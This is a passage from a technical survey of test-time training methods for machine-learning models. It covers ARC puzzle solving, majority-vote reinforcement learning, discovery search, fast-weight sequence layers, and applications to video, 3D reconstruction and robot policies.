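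In the experiments, SIFT picked 50 passages from the 200 nearest. This selection added less than 5% to the retrieval time, even with 1,000 candidates. With a GPT-2 model of 124 million parameters, training on the nearest neighbours reduced bits per byte to 78.3% of the frozen model's, and training on SIFT's selection reduced it to 73.5%. On descriptions of medical research grants, the figures were 84.9% and 53.8%, while on court opinions and mathematics exercises the two methods did equally well. Training 50 times on the single nearest passage raised bits per byte to 133.3% of the frozen model's, so adaptation can make a model worse when the database contains many duplicates.

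Hübotter and colleagues also tested stronger models. The 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3, trained through LoRA on passages selected by SIFT, predicted text better than the frozen 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 and the frozen 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Training matched or beat placing the same passages in the input, with gains of more than 25% on mathematics and code. But the database came from the same sources as the test texts, and few real uses would have such a close match. Both studies also measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether they answered questions or wrote working code more often.

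The uncertainty estimate can also limit compute. It has a correlation of about 0.4 with the model's error, so SIFT can stop before step $n$ once $\sigma_n>1/(\alpha n)$, where $\alpha$ sets how much improvement each step must bring. With $\alpha=0.1$, training stops after 20 steps if $\sigma_n$ stays at 0.5.

### Learning a puzzle from its own examples

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, consists of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 × 30 cells. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of input and output grids that follow the same hidden rule, such as "fill every closed shape with red". The solver gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new input, and only an exact match counts. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a model can't rely on having practised it in training.

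The solved pairs are labelled data, though very few. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, turn them into a training set for each puzzle:

1. Remove one pair and treat it as the question, with the remaining pairs as its examples. Repeat for every pair, and shuffle the order of the examples.
2. Make further copies by rotating or flipping all the grids or swapping their colours. The rule changes in a consistent way, so the copies are valid puzzles too. The total is capped at 250.
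3. Train a new set of LoRA matrices on these small puzzles. The loss covers the held-out output and every example output after the first.
4. Solve several transformed versions of the real puzzle, undo each transformation, and vote. The three most common answers within each transformation go forward to a final vote, which picks two.

The first step makes four small puzzles from a puzzle with four pairs. Applying the eight rotations and reflections of a square to each gives 32, before any reordering or recolouring.

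Akyürek and colleagues started from Llama models that they had already fine-tuned on synthetic puzzles. On 80 test puzzles, the 1-billion-parameter model solved 5% with the examples in its input and frozen weights, and 29% with TTT. Leaving out the transformed copies lowered the TTT score by 55% in relative terms. Training on input–output pairs without other examples alongside them lowered it by 38%. The leave-one-out format probably helps because it trains the model to infer a rule from examples, as the real puzzle requires. Sharing one set of LoRA matrices among all the puzzles lowered the score by 24%, since updates for different rules can conflict.

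On the full public set of 400 puzzles, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 18.3% to 47.1%, a gain that came from voting as well as the weight updates. Starting from BARC, a stronger fine-tuned model, the method reached 53.0%. Adding a system that writes programs to solve the puzzles raised this to 61.9%, close to the human average of 60.2%. The combined system scored 47.5% on hidden puzzles, which is a more reliable measure because the researchers had tuned their settings on 80 of the public puzzles.

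BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 language and logic tasks, allows a cleaner comparison with in-context learning. Akyürek and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B ten solved examples of each task, with no transformed copies and no voting. The model scored 40.9% without examples, 50.5% with the examples in its input and 57.8% after training on them. Treating each example as a separate training item gave only 51.5%. Compared with in-context learning, training raised accuracy by at least two points on twelve tasks and lowered it by at least that much on two. The largest gains were on tasks with a regular structure, such as closing brackets correctly. Accuracy at evaluating true-or-false expressions, which takes several steps of calculation, fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. The models answered without writing out their reasoning, so the experiment does not show whether longer reasoning would have raised accuracy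 as much.

### Small models and the state of ARC

TTT can also work without a large pretrained model. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by the developer mvakde (2026), describes a small transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. ARC-AGI-1 is the current name of the original corpus. Training and answering together cost 67 cents. The model trains on ARC's training puzzles and the solved pairs of the evaluation puzzles, but not on the test answers.

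The model trains on all the evaluation puzzles together rather than adapting to each one as it arrives. When mvakde trained on each puzzle separately, accuracy fell to 20%. The low cost therefore applies only when all the puzzles are available in advance. Accuracy also fell to 24% without a learned vector identifying each puzzle, or with a position code that treated the grid as a single line of cells.

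Other small models have scored higher. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, 2026) treats the grids as images and reaches 60.4% with a vision transformer trained only on ARC data and then adapted to each new task. A 50-million-parameter model in the collection *arc tiny transformer models* solves 9.0% of the puzzles in one attempt with its weights frozen. It solves 47.75% when all its weights are updated and 128 answers to transformed versions are combined by vote, though how much of that gain comes from voting is unknown.

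Large frozen models have since overtaken all of these systems. ARC Prize's *Results*, current to 20 November 2026, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where mvakde's model scored 7%. GPT-6.2 also scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with interactive games whose rules the player has to discover, but this required a special test set-up, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

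Contest entries, which must run offline on limited hardware, have improved almost as fast. Faisal reports a winning score of 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in December 2026, up from 24.03% a year earlier. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Its agents write programs that transform the grids, test them on the examples and revise the results. The entry also scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 without training any weights on the test games. Its agents learned each game's rules by experimenting and keeping notes in files.

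Weight updates are therefore no longer necessary for a high ARC score, but the frozen models had far more preparation. mvakde argues that their progress comes from later training on large amounts of puzzle-like data, and points out that models without that training still score in single digits on ARC-AGI-2. The case for TTT is still strong where such data are scarce.

### Majority votes as rewards

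Many prompts contain no solved examples. A common way to improve a frozen model's answers is to sample many answers to the same prompt and choose the most frequent. Niu and colleagues classify this as test-time scaling, which uses more computation without changing the model, and distinguish it from test-time learning.

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a model using the majority vote among its own answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sample 64 answers to each question and take the most common one as the label. An answer that matches the label gets a reward of 1 and any other gets 0. The model then trains on 32 of the samples, which makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Training makes 10 to 80 passes over the whole benchmark, depending on its size. The method never uses the true answers, but the model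 trains on every test question many times before the final evaluation.

The table gives the percentage of single answers that were correct. AIME, AMC and MATH-500 contain competition mathematics, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, frozen | 12.9 | 35.6 | 46.7 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TTRL | 40.2 | 68.1 | 83.4 | 27.7 |
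| Llama-3.1-8B, frozen | 4.6 | 23.3 | 48.6 | 30.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TTRL | 10.0 | 32.3 | 63.7 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B without long reasoning, frozen | 26.9 | 57.8 | 82.3 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3-8B without long reasoning, TTRL | 46.7 | 69.1 | 89.3 | 53.0 |

Some of this improvement may come from more concise answers rather than better mathematics. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty and found that, before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 25.9% on the easiest problems and 36.3% on those of medium difficulty. A model limited only by its mathematical ability would do best on the easiest problems. After TTRL, its score on the easiest problems rose to 71.2%, and its average answer to them shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Answers were limited to 3,072 tokens, so before training the model may often have reached the limit without finishing. Accuracy on the hardest problems rose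 less, from 22.3% to 39.2%.

TTRL also helped models that already reason at length. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, limited to about 32,000 tokens per answer, improved from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME. TTRL therefore added to what long reasoning had achieved, although the study did not compare the two at equal compute.

On every benchmark in Zuo and colleagues' comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right more often with a single answer after training than the frozen model was with a vote over 64 samples. The trained model had used far more computation, since 80 passes over AIME at 64 samples each come to 5,120 samples per question. But a larger vote can help the frozen model only up to a point, because the vote converges on that model's most common answer, while training can change which answer is most common.

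### When agreement is misleading

Agreement among samples can serve as a proxy for correctness because independent attempts at a problem tend to produce the same right answer but different wrong ones. If the right answer appears in 40% of samples and no wrong answer exceeds 20%, the most common answer among 64 samples will almost always be right.

TTRL improved AIME results even though the majority answer, which it used as the label, was often wrong. Early in training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer was right on only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". Suppose the right answer is 12 and eight samples give 7, 7, 12, 3, 20, 5, 9 and 41. The label is 7, the most common answer. Five of the eight rewards are still correct, because the samples that match neither 7 nor 12 are wrong and get no reward.

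On that question, only the wrong answer, 7, is rewarded and the right answer, 12, counts as a failure, so the update favours 7. A high share of correct rewards can hide this problem, because most of them correctly mark wrong answers as wrong. The improvement has to come from questions where the vote is right, and from skills learned there that carry over to the others.

If a wrong answer appears in 40% of samples and the right one in 20%, taking more samples makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong. The expected reward equals the share of samples that match the majority answer, so the model can raise it by giving that answer more often. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which a common wrong answer earns rewards and gains a larger share of the vote each round. Entropy minimisation has the same weakness, but with class probabilities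 instead of whole answers.

Several later methods try to stop a model from reinforcing its own wrong answers. *Tool Verification* checks answers with external tools, which can overrule a wrong answer even when it is the most common one. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as a label only when agreement is strong, and otherwise trains the model mainly by marking unlikely answers as wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases rewards on the distribution of dozens of sampled answers, because reducing them to one winning answer discards information about the alternatives. Requiring strong agreement and using finer rewards both reduce the damage from uncertain votes, but correcting a model that is consistently wrong requires outside evidence.

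### Searching for one excellent solution

Some problems have solutions that can be scored reliably even though nobody knows the best one. For example, anyone can time a program or check a mathematical bound by calculation. TTT-Discover, a method from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, uses such scores to train a language model on a single scientific problem. Only the model's best attempt matters, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning tries to make the average attempt good. The model is of no further use once it has found that best attempt.

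The training objective therefore gives extra weight to the highest scores:

$$J_\beta(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\log\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\,e^{\beta R(s,a)}\Big].$$

In this formula, $s$ is an earlier solution that the model starts from, $a$ is its new attempt and $R$ is the score. Each attempt's gradient gets a weight of $e^{\beta R}$ divided by the average of $e^{\beta R}$ over the attempts. If three attempts score 1.0 and one scores 1.5, then at $\beta=2$ the best attempt gets a weight of 1.90 and the others get 0.70 each. At $\beta=10$ the weights are 3.92 and 0.03. A large $\beta$ makes early training unstable, while a small one gives too little weight to the tiny improvements that come later, so the method adjusts $\beta$ for each starting solution.

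The method chooses starting solutions from a store of earlier attempts. Each solution $s$ gets the score

$$Q(s)+c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)},$$

where $Q(s)$ is the best result reached so far from that solution, $P(s)$ is larger for solutions that themselves rank highly, $n(s)$ counts how often the search has built on it or its descendants, $T$ is the total number of such expansions and $c$ sets how much to explore. The second term falls with use, which sends the search back to neglected solutions.

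Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran this on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, updating LoRA matrices of rank 32. They used 50 training steps of 512 attempts each, or 25,600 attempts in all. They estimate the cost at about $500 per problem, or about two cents per attempt.

The paper reports results for every problem attempted and compares most of them with 25,600 independent attempts by the frozen model. In the table, an arrow shows whether lower or higher is better. The records are those that stood at the time of the comparison.

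| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | Frozen, 25,600 attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap, bound (↓) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality, bound (↓) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality, bound (↑) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul program on an H100, microseconds (↓) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
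| MLA program on an MI300X, microseconds (↓) | 1,654 | – | 2,286 | 1,669 |
| AtCoder contest 39, score (↑) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder contest 58, score in millions (↑) | 847.67 | 848.37 | 772.43 | 848.41 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data, score (↑) | 0.64 | – | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The Erdős problem is to find how evenly the differences between two halves of a list of whole numbers can be spread out. The autocorrelation inequalities concern how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. For both, the model writes code that constructs a function proving a bound. TriMul and MLA are operations inside large neural networks, and the task is to write faster programs to run them on graphics processors. The AtCoder contest problems involve planning and geometry and are based on industrial problems.

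Training beat repeated sampling on all eight, but the improvements varied in value. On the Erdős problem, the frozen model had already beaten the previous record by sampling alone. The winning margin in AtCoder contest 39 was 65 points, about 0.01%, and the search started from another AI system's program that would have placed fifth. TTT-Discover did not beat the best earlier result on the second autocorrelation inequality or on MLA. In a separate test on packing circles into a square, a smaller model only matched the best known results.

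The TriMul results are the most convincing because the gap is large. The program was also more than twice as fast as the best human entry on an older graphics processor, although the researchers had not timed any attempts on it during training. The competition's organisers judged its strategy similar to the best human entries but better executed, and warned that its use of lower-precision numbers could cause problems in full workloads. The gap was small on the cell data. OpenEvolve, which prompts a frozen model to improve earlier solutions, scored 0.70 with the same number of attempts, compared with TTT-Discover's 0.71. A biologist who reviewed that result cautioned that a better benchmark score may not lead to new biological findings.

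A further experiment on TriMul shows how much the method's success depends on training. The researchers timed the best program from each version on their own H100 set-up.

| Version | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts, frozen model | 5,352 |
| Training, but always starting from scratch | 5,274 |
| Reusing earlier solutions, frozen model | 2,061 |
| Reuse, and training for the average score | 1,986 |
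| Reuse, and training for the best score | 1,203 |

Training gave almost no improvement without the store of earlier solutions, while reusing those solutions without training gave most of the improvement over independent attempts. Reuse alone did not match the best human time of 1,371, but the full method beat it. A variant with the same training objective but a simpler rule for choosing earlier solutions also beat it, with a time of 1,329. All versions made the same number of attempts, but the trained ones needed more computation because they also computed gradients. The comparison covers one problem, with one reported time for each version.

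TTT-Discover needs scores that rise gradually, because a model that fails every attempt at a pass-or-fail problem gets the same reward each time and has nothing to learn from. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, faced this difficulty at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where a proof either passes the checker or fails. According to Yuksekgonul and colleagues, the system generated easier versions of each problem, trained on them and reached silver-medal standard.

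## Sequence models whose memory is trained as they read

The methods so far add training to a model designed to run with fixed weights, as when a language model trains on one puzzle's examples. Other networks have the training built in, with layers whose weights change with every piece of text, video or sensor data, both during ordinary training and after deployment. Researchers call these fast weights, and they store information about earlier input. The rest of the network stays fixed once ordinary training ends.

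### A layer that contains a small model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and needs some record of the earlier tokens to predict the next one. In a transformer, attention provides that record. Each token produces three vectors, called the key, value and query. Attention stores every key and value, compares each new query with all the stored keys, and outputs a mixture of the values whose keys match best. This gives almost exact recall, but the store and the work per token grow with the text. A recurrent network instead updates a hidden state of fixed size. Its work per token is constant, but it has to compress everything it has read into that state.

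Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, turned the hidden state into a small model $f$ with weights $W$. For each token $x_t$, this TTT layer computes a reconstruction loss, which measures how well $f$ predicts the token's value from its key:

$$\ell(W;x_t)=\lVert f(\theta_K x_t;W)-\theta_V x_t\rVert^2 .$$

The layer then takes a gradient step and applies the updated model to the token's query:

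$$W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta\,\nabla\ell(W_{t-1};x_t),\qquad z_t=f(\theta_Q x_t;W_t).$$

The matrices $\theta_K$, $\theta_V$ and $\theta_Q$, which produce the key, value and query, are fixed after training. A 64 × 64 matrix $W$ holds 4,096 numbers however long the text is. Attention with keys and values of width 64 stores 1,280 numbers after ten tokens and 128 million after a million tokens.

A memory with a single weight shows how the update behaves. Many later papers, including Loo, Tumma and colleagues (2026), in *ParaTTT*, put a factor of ½ in front of the loss. For a linear model the step is then

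$$W\leftarrow W+\eta\,(v-Wk)\,k,$$

where $k$ is the key and $v$ the value. This is the delta rule, which dates from 1960. Start with $W=0$, $k=1$, a target of $v=2$ and a step of $\eta=0.5$. The first token moves the weight to 1 and the second moves it to 1.5. If the target now changes to 4, the third token moves the weight to 2.75. Each step closes half of the remaining gap, so the memory follows the change but lags behind it.

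Trained layers can take far smaller steps. Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, measured the effective step in the layers of a 760-million-parameter model and found typical values between 0.001 and 0.04. Under the plain delta rule, halving the error with a step of 0.04 takes 17 writes to the same key. The trained layers also normalise their predictions, so this is only a rough guide to how quickly they correct errors.

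Training the whole network involves two nested loops. The inner loop takes gradient steps on $W$. The outer loop adjusts everything else, including the three matrices and the initial weights $W_0$, so that the network predicts the next token well after the inner steps. This requires gradients of gradients. The outer loop also learns which reconstruction task helps, so researchers don't have to guess a suitable auxiliary task, as they did with rotation prediction.

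Sun and colleagues compared two TTT versions, one with a linear $f$ and one with a two-layer network, against Mamba, a leading recurrent design of the time, using models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. With 2,000 tokens of context, the methods performed about equally. On books, Mamba stopped improving beyond 16,000 tokens of context, while both TTT versions kept improving up to 32,000, as a transformer does.

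This is evidence of better memory, not of adaptation to distribution shift. Every sequence starts from the same $W_0$, and the outer loop has already optimised the updates for text of the same kind. Testing for adaptation to shift would require sequences from conditions absent in training, and a comparison with a network that has another kind of memory. Freezing the fast weights is a poor baseline because it removes a memory that the rest of the network was trained to use.

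### Linear attention and the argument about memory

Linear attention is an older recurrent method that drops the step in which attention converts its comparisons into weights. Its state is a running sum, $\sum_s v_s k_s^{\top}$, which it multiplies by the query. Sun and colleagues prove that a TTT layer gives the same output if $f$ is linear, $W_0=0$, and the layer computes every gradient at $W_0$ instead of at the latest weights. The prediction at $W_0$ is always zero, so each step adds to the weights without subtracting what they already predict. In the one-number example, the weight would go to 1, 2 and 4, and a fourth token with the target 4 would raise it to 6. With the delta rule, the weight would reach 3.375 after that token and continue towards 4.

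Adding without subtracting also causes interference between stored pairs. *Double-Take* (2026) calculates that for random keys with $d$ components, the interference from other pairs has an expected strength of $(N-1)/d$ relative to the correct signal, where $N$ is the number of pairs. With 64 components, the expected interference is as strong as the correct signal at 65 pairs.

Most TTT layers are more elaborate than this, but Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, argue that many of them also reduce to linear attention and do not work by memorising key-value pairs. They tested LaCT, a TTT design for long inputs, and ViTTT, an image classifier. Taking more inner steps at test time fitted the keys to the values better but made the models worse at their tasks. Replacing the query with the key made almost no difference. When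 they retrained the models with gradient ascent as the inner update, which worsens the inner fit at every step, LaCT's perplexity improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19.

Their theorem covers any inner model whose last layer is linear and has no added constant. Its output can be written as

$$o_t=\hat q_t\Big(S_0+\sum_{i\le t}\hat k_i^{\top}\hat v_i\Big),$$

where $\hat q_t$ and $\hat k_i$ are the query and key after they pass through the inner model's earlier layers, and $\hat v_i$ is the downward gradient step at the layer's output. With gradient ascent, $\hat v_i$ changes sign, and the outer loop can learn to compensate.

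The equation is exact, but $\hat k_i$ and $\hat v_i$ may depend on everything the layer has read so far. With a squared-error loss, $\hat v_i$ is proportional to the prediction error, so the delta rule also fits this form. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether a layer corrects what it has stored. Plain linear attention also stores associations between keys and values, so reducing a layer to it would not show that the layer has no memory.

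When LaCT was simplified step by step, updating only the last layer of the inner model improved perplexity from 16.43 to 15.93. Reducing the whole design to plain linear attention gave 16.80. Much of the complexity in such layers therefore seems to add little on ordinary text.

Hu replies to the gradient-ascent argument. With LaCT's loss, which falls as the inner product between prediction and value grows, a layer trained by ascent can store the negative of what a layer trained by descent stores. If a later matrix also has the opposite sign, the two networks compute the same output. Equal performance after retraining is therefore expected even if both layers are memories.

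Hu also changed the updates in released TTT-Linear models, which use a squared-error loss, and measured perplexity on about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*.

| Change to the updates | 760M parameters | 1.3B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Subtraction of the current prediction removed | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| No updates | 54.18 | 50.56 |
| Gradient ascent, without retraining | 2,596 | 1,530 |

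The models depend heavily on their updates, but removing the part that subtracts the current prediction makes them only about 3% worse. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that simple additive storage accounts for most of the benefit. A novel read in windows of 2,048 tokens may rarely require a model to overwrite an old association, so the test is weak evidence about tasks in which facts change. The sign of the update can matter: in a small separate experiment with a squared-error loss, a classifier that Hu trained from scratch reached 79.5% accuracy with gradient descent and 70.4% with gradient ascent.

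### Training on the next token itself

Liu and colleagues exclude one important design from their argument. TTT-E2E, which Tandon and colleagues published in December 2025, has no keys, values or reconstruction loss in its updates. As the model reads a long text, it trains on predicting that text's next token, which is also the task it is scored on:

$$W_i=W_{i-1}-\eta\,\frac1b\sum_{t\in\text{batch }i}\nabla\ell_t(W_{i-1}),$$

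where $\ell_t$ is the usual language-modelling loss on token $t$ and each batch has $b=1{,}000$ or so tokens.

Doing this to an ordinary trained model is an old technique called dynamic evaluation. Its weakness is that the original training optimised the weights for use without further updates. Tandon and colleagues instead run the updates during training and choose the initial weights that minimise the average loss as the model updates. They compared the two methods on a toy transformer without attention, which could remember earlier tokens only through its updates. Dynamic evaluation barely improved its predictions, but with initial weights trained for updating, it predicted almost as well as a transformer with full attention.

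The full model keeps attention but limits it to the latest 8,000 tokens, so the updates have to carry any information from further back. They change only the MLP layers, which process each token separately, in the last quarter of the transformer blocks. Updating the attention or normalisation layers as well made training unstable. Each updated block also has a second MLP that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in training. In a 24-layer model, updating one or three layers was not enough to keep up with full attention as the text grew longer. Updating six was enough, and updating twelve was no better.

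With 3 billion parameters, TTT-E2E had a lower loss than full attention at every context length up to 128,000 tokens. The recurrent models Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, which adds gradual forgetting to the delta rule, fell behind as the context grew. TTT-E2E also processed a 128,000-token prompt 2.7 times as fast as full attention on an H100 graphics processor, because the computation it needs per token does not grow with the length of the context.

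Most of the advantage over full attention is on the earlier tokens. It appears even in the first thousand, before the model has taken any gradient step, so not all of the lower loss comes from remembering the text. Tandon and colleagues attribute this to the initial weights needing to be good only at the start of a text, since later updates will handle the rest. The updates are still essential to the method. In a smaller model with 8,000 tokens of context, the loss was 2.827 with full attention, 2.825 with the modified architecture and no updates, and 2.805 with updates, which is about 2% lower in perplexity.

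Exact recall is poor. In one test, the model has to repeat a pass-key hidden in a long text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and its last column shows the percentage of the text that fits in the attention window.

| Length of text (tokens) | Full attention | 8,000-token window, no updates | TTT-E2E | Text inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
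| 16,000 | 100% | 50% | 46% | 50% |
| 32,000 | 100% | 26% | 24% | 25% |
| 64,000 | 100% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| 128,000 | 99% | 7% | 6% | 6% |

TTT-E2E finds the key about as often as it would if it succeeded only when the key was within the window. The updates seem to retain a text's style and subject, which help predict its next words, but lose arbitrary details. A user might not notice this loss when asking for a summary of a long report, but would notice it when asking for a serial number from page 12.

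Training also took 3.4 times as long as with full attention at 8,000 tokens, the length at which developers usually use most of their training compute, but it was 1.2 times as fast at 128,000 tokens.

### Larger chunks and faster hardware

A graphics processor works efficiently when it does many calculations for each byte it fetches from memory. A TTT layer that updates after every few tokens does the opposite, since it keeps fetching its weights to process very little data. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Done Right*, calculate the ratio for multiplying an $h\times h$ weight matrix by a chunk of $b$ tokens:

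$$r=\frac{2h^2b}{2h^2+4hb}=\frac{b}{1+2b/h}.$$

An H100 needs to perform about 290 operations per byte to run at full speed. With $h=1{,}024$, a chunk of 16 tokens gives 15.5 operations per byte, and a chunk of 2,048 tokens gives 410. Earlier TTT layers updated their weights every 16 to 64 tokens and often used less than 5% of a processor's capacity.

Their design, LaCT, updates once per chunk of 2,048 to a million tokens and uses up to 70% of an A100's capacity. This efficiency allows larger memories, so the fast weights can amount to 40% or more of the model's parameters, compared with 0.1% to 5% in earlier designs. LaCT's update ignores the order of tokens within a chunk, so the model also needs attention over a local window. The window is very important for text. Loo and colleagues trained a 340-million-parameter LaCT model without it, and the model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles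 was 463, compared with about 26 for the other designs.

Large chunks also make the gradients stale, because the layer computes them all with the weights it had at the start of the chunk. Within one chunk, a linear memory starting from zero behaves like linear attention, adding each token's update without correcting for earlier ones. In a small model, Sun and colleagues lowered perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35 by replacing a single 2,048-token batch with batches of 16 tokens, the largest gain from any part of their design.

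ParaTTT is designed to combine speed with fresh gradients. It estimates the gradients for all tokens at once, computes the weights those gradients would produce, and uses these weights to recompute the gradients. Two rounds approximate the token-by-token result well enough in training. A 340-million-parameter model trained 4.9 times as fast as the original two-layer TTT design, but only about a third as fast as the simpler linear methods. With 1.3 billion parameters, its perplexity on Wikipedia was 15.21, compared with 15.78 for Gated DeltaNet and 15.04 for a transformer. On SWDE, which tests the extraction of facts from web pages, ParaTTT scored 62.8, Gated DeltaNet 59.0 and the transformer 75.3. Each ParaTTT result comes from a single training run.

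Other studies find less benefit from a nonlinear memory. *Modular TTT* (2026) systematically varied each component of the layer, and its best version performed about as well as Gated DeltaNet. In *DeltaTTT*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) found that correcting a nonlinear memory can even make it less accurate. They trained two versions of a LaCT-based model with half a billion parameters. One computed each gradient at the current weights, and the other computed all gradients at the initial weights, ignoring everything already stored. The second version found a hidden item in long texts 37.9% of the time, compared with 28.3% for the first.

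The likely reason is that a layer processes each token only once. When Li and colleagues fitted memories to a fixed set of keys and values, a linear memory could have the lower error after one pass, and the two-layer network did better only with more passes. To address this, they gave each of the network's two layers its own target and delta rule. The first layer predicts the value from the key, and the second predicts it again from the first layer's output. This raised the score to 50.5%, well below full attention's 72.4%.

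### Video and three-dimensional scenes

Images and video suit large chunks better than text does because their natural units contain many tokens. For video generation, Zhang and colleagues adapted a 14-billion-parameter model that produced all frames together to generate video in order. Each chunk covers three frames, local attention handles the detail within the window, and the fast weights carry information from earlier frames. The model generates videos of up to 56,000 tokens. Dalal and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, used TTT layers to generate one-minute videos.

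LaCT can also render a scene from new viewpoints. The layers update once on all the input photographs (up to 128, or about a million tokens), then stay fixed while the model renders as many new views as needed. Zhang and colleagues report that, with 128 photographs, LaCT produces better images than 3D Gaussian splatting, a standard method that fits a cloud of coloured blobs to each scene.

*TTT3R* (2025) applies the idea to CUT3R, an already trained model that reconstructs the shape of a scene from a stream of images. CUT3R uses a state of fixed size, and its reconstructions get worse as the stream gets longer. TTT3R treats that state as fast weights and updates it with a new formula that needs no fine-tuning. The formula runs as part of the normal processing of each image, at the original speed and with 6 GB of graphics memory. Because it computes the change to the state directly, TTT3R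 is closer to gradient-free TTA than to TTT in the strict sense.

*Info3R* (2026) compares CUT3R and TTT3R on NRGBD, a set of indoor scenes. With 50 images, the error in the position of the reconstructed points was 0.041 for CUT3R and 0.034 for TTT3R. With 200 images, the errors were 0.133 and 0.063, so TTT3R slows the loss of accuracy but does not stop it. Info3R's own method, which adjusts the updates to the information in each image, had an error of 0.043 with 200 images and 0.072 with 400.

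The mismatch between training and use in these results is in the length of the stream, and the remedy is to lose less of what the model has already seen. *Test3R* (2025) instead aims to adapt a model to a new visual domain. It updates a reconstruction model's parameters on the test images so that reconstructions from different pairs of images agree with one another. Despite its similar name, it is related to the auxiliary-task methods for image classifiers.

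### Robots that use several minutes of history

Most robot policies choose their next movement from only the current or last few camera images. This is a problem in long tasks, because two stages can look the same. If the images don't show whether a screw has already been tightened, the policy may skip the step or repeat it.

*RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, July 2026) added TTT layers to GR00T N1.7, an NVIDIA model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. Attention handles each timestep separately, and the TTT layers carry information from one timestep to the next. Each TTT layer's memory is a two-layer network. A learned gate starts close to zero, so the new layers barely affect the pretrained model at first. Jiang and colleagues pretrained the system on sequences of up to 8,000 timesteps, or more than four minutes. The time needed to choose a movement doesn't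 grow with the length of the history.

They tested it on three assembly tasks with a two-armed robot: a toy car, electronic circuits, and a "Gear Bot", whose assembly has ten stages and takes about five minutes. One comparison policy replaces the TTT layers with Gated DeltaNet layers. The table shows how many trials each policy completed in full.

| Policy | Toy car | Circuit | Gear Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
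| GR00T N1.7, current images only | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| GR00T N1.7 with one past frame | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| Gated DeltaNet layers | 3 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| RoboTTT | 9 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 2 of 10 |

On a scale that gives credit for partly finished assemblies, RoboTTT averaged 79%, compared with 56% for Gated DeltaNet and 42% for the single-step policy. Two successes against none on the ten-stage task could easily be chance, but across all three tasks RoboTTT completed 24 of 50 trials and the next best policy completed 11. In an earlier round of tests, RoboTTT's average score rose from 43.9% when it was pretrained with 1,000 timesteps of history to 71.5% with 8,000. Gated DeltaNet showed no such trend.

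Some of the tests required more than remembering the current stage. Jiang and colleagues showed the robot one video of a person assembling a circuit in a configuration that was not in its training data. The accompanying instruction didn't say which circuit to build. RoboTTT built the right circuit in six of ten trials, and the Gated DeltaNet version in none. RoboTTT thus learned a new task from one example, but the training had included many such pairs of videos and robot movements. In another test, a person removed a part that the robot had just installed. RoboTTT put it back in 33 of 40 trials, Gated DeltaNet in 31 and the single-step policy in 21. All the policies had trained on half an hour of similar interruptions. Neither experiment tested how the layers cope with changes to the lighting, the camera or the look of the scene, which Hansen and colleagues did test when they adapted robot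 policies after deployment.

A later paper, *Test-Time Training as Residual Memory for Robot Policies* (2026), re-implemented RoboTTT on a different robot model with less success. On an eight-stage tidying task that takes about three minutes, neither this version nor the policy without memory completed a full episode, and a policy with an explicit memory did better. Training used about an hour of demonstrations per task, compared with five to eight hours in the original study, which may explain part of the difference in results.

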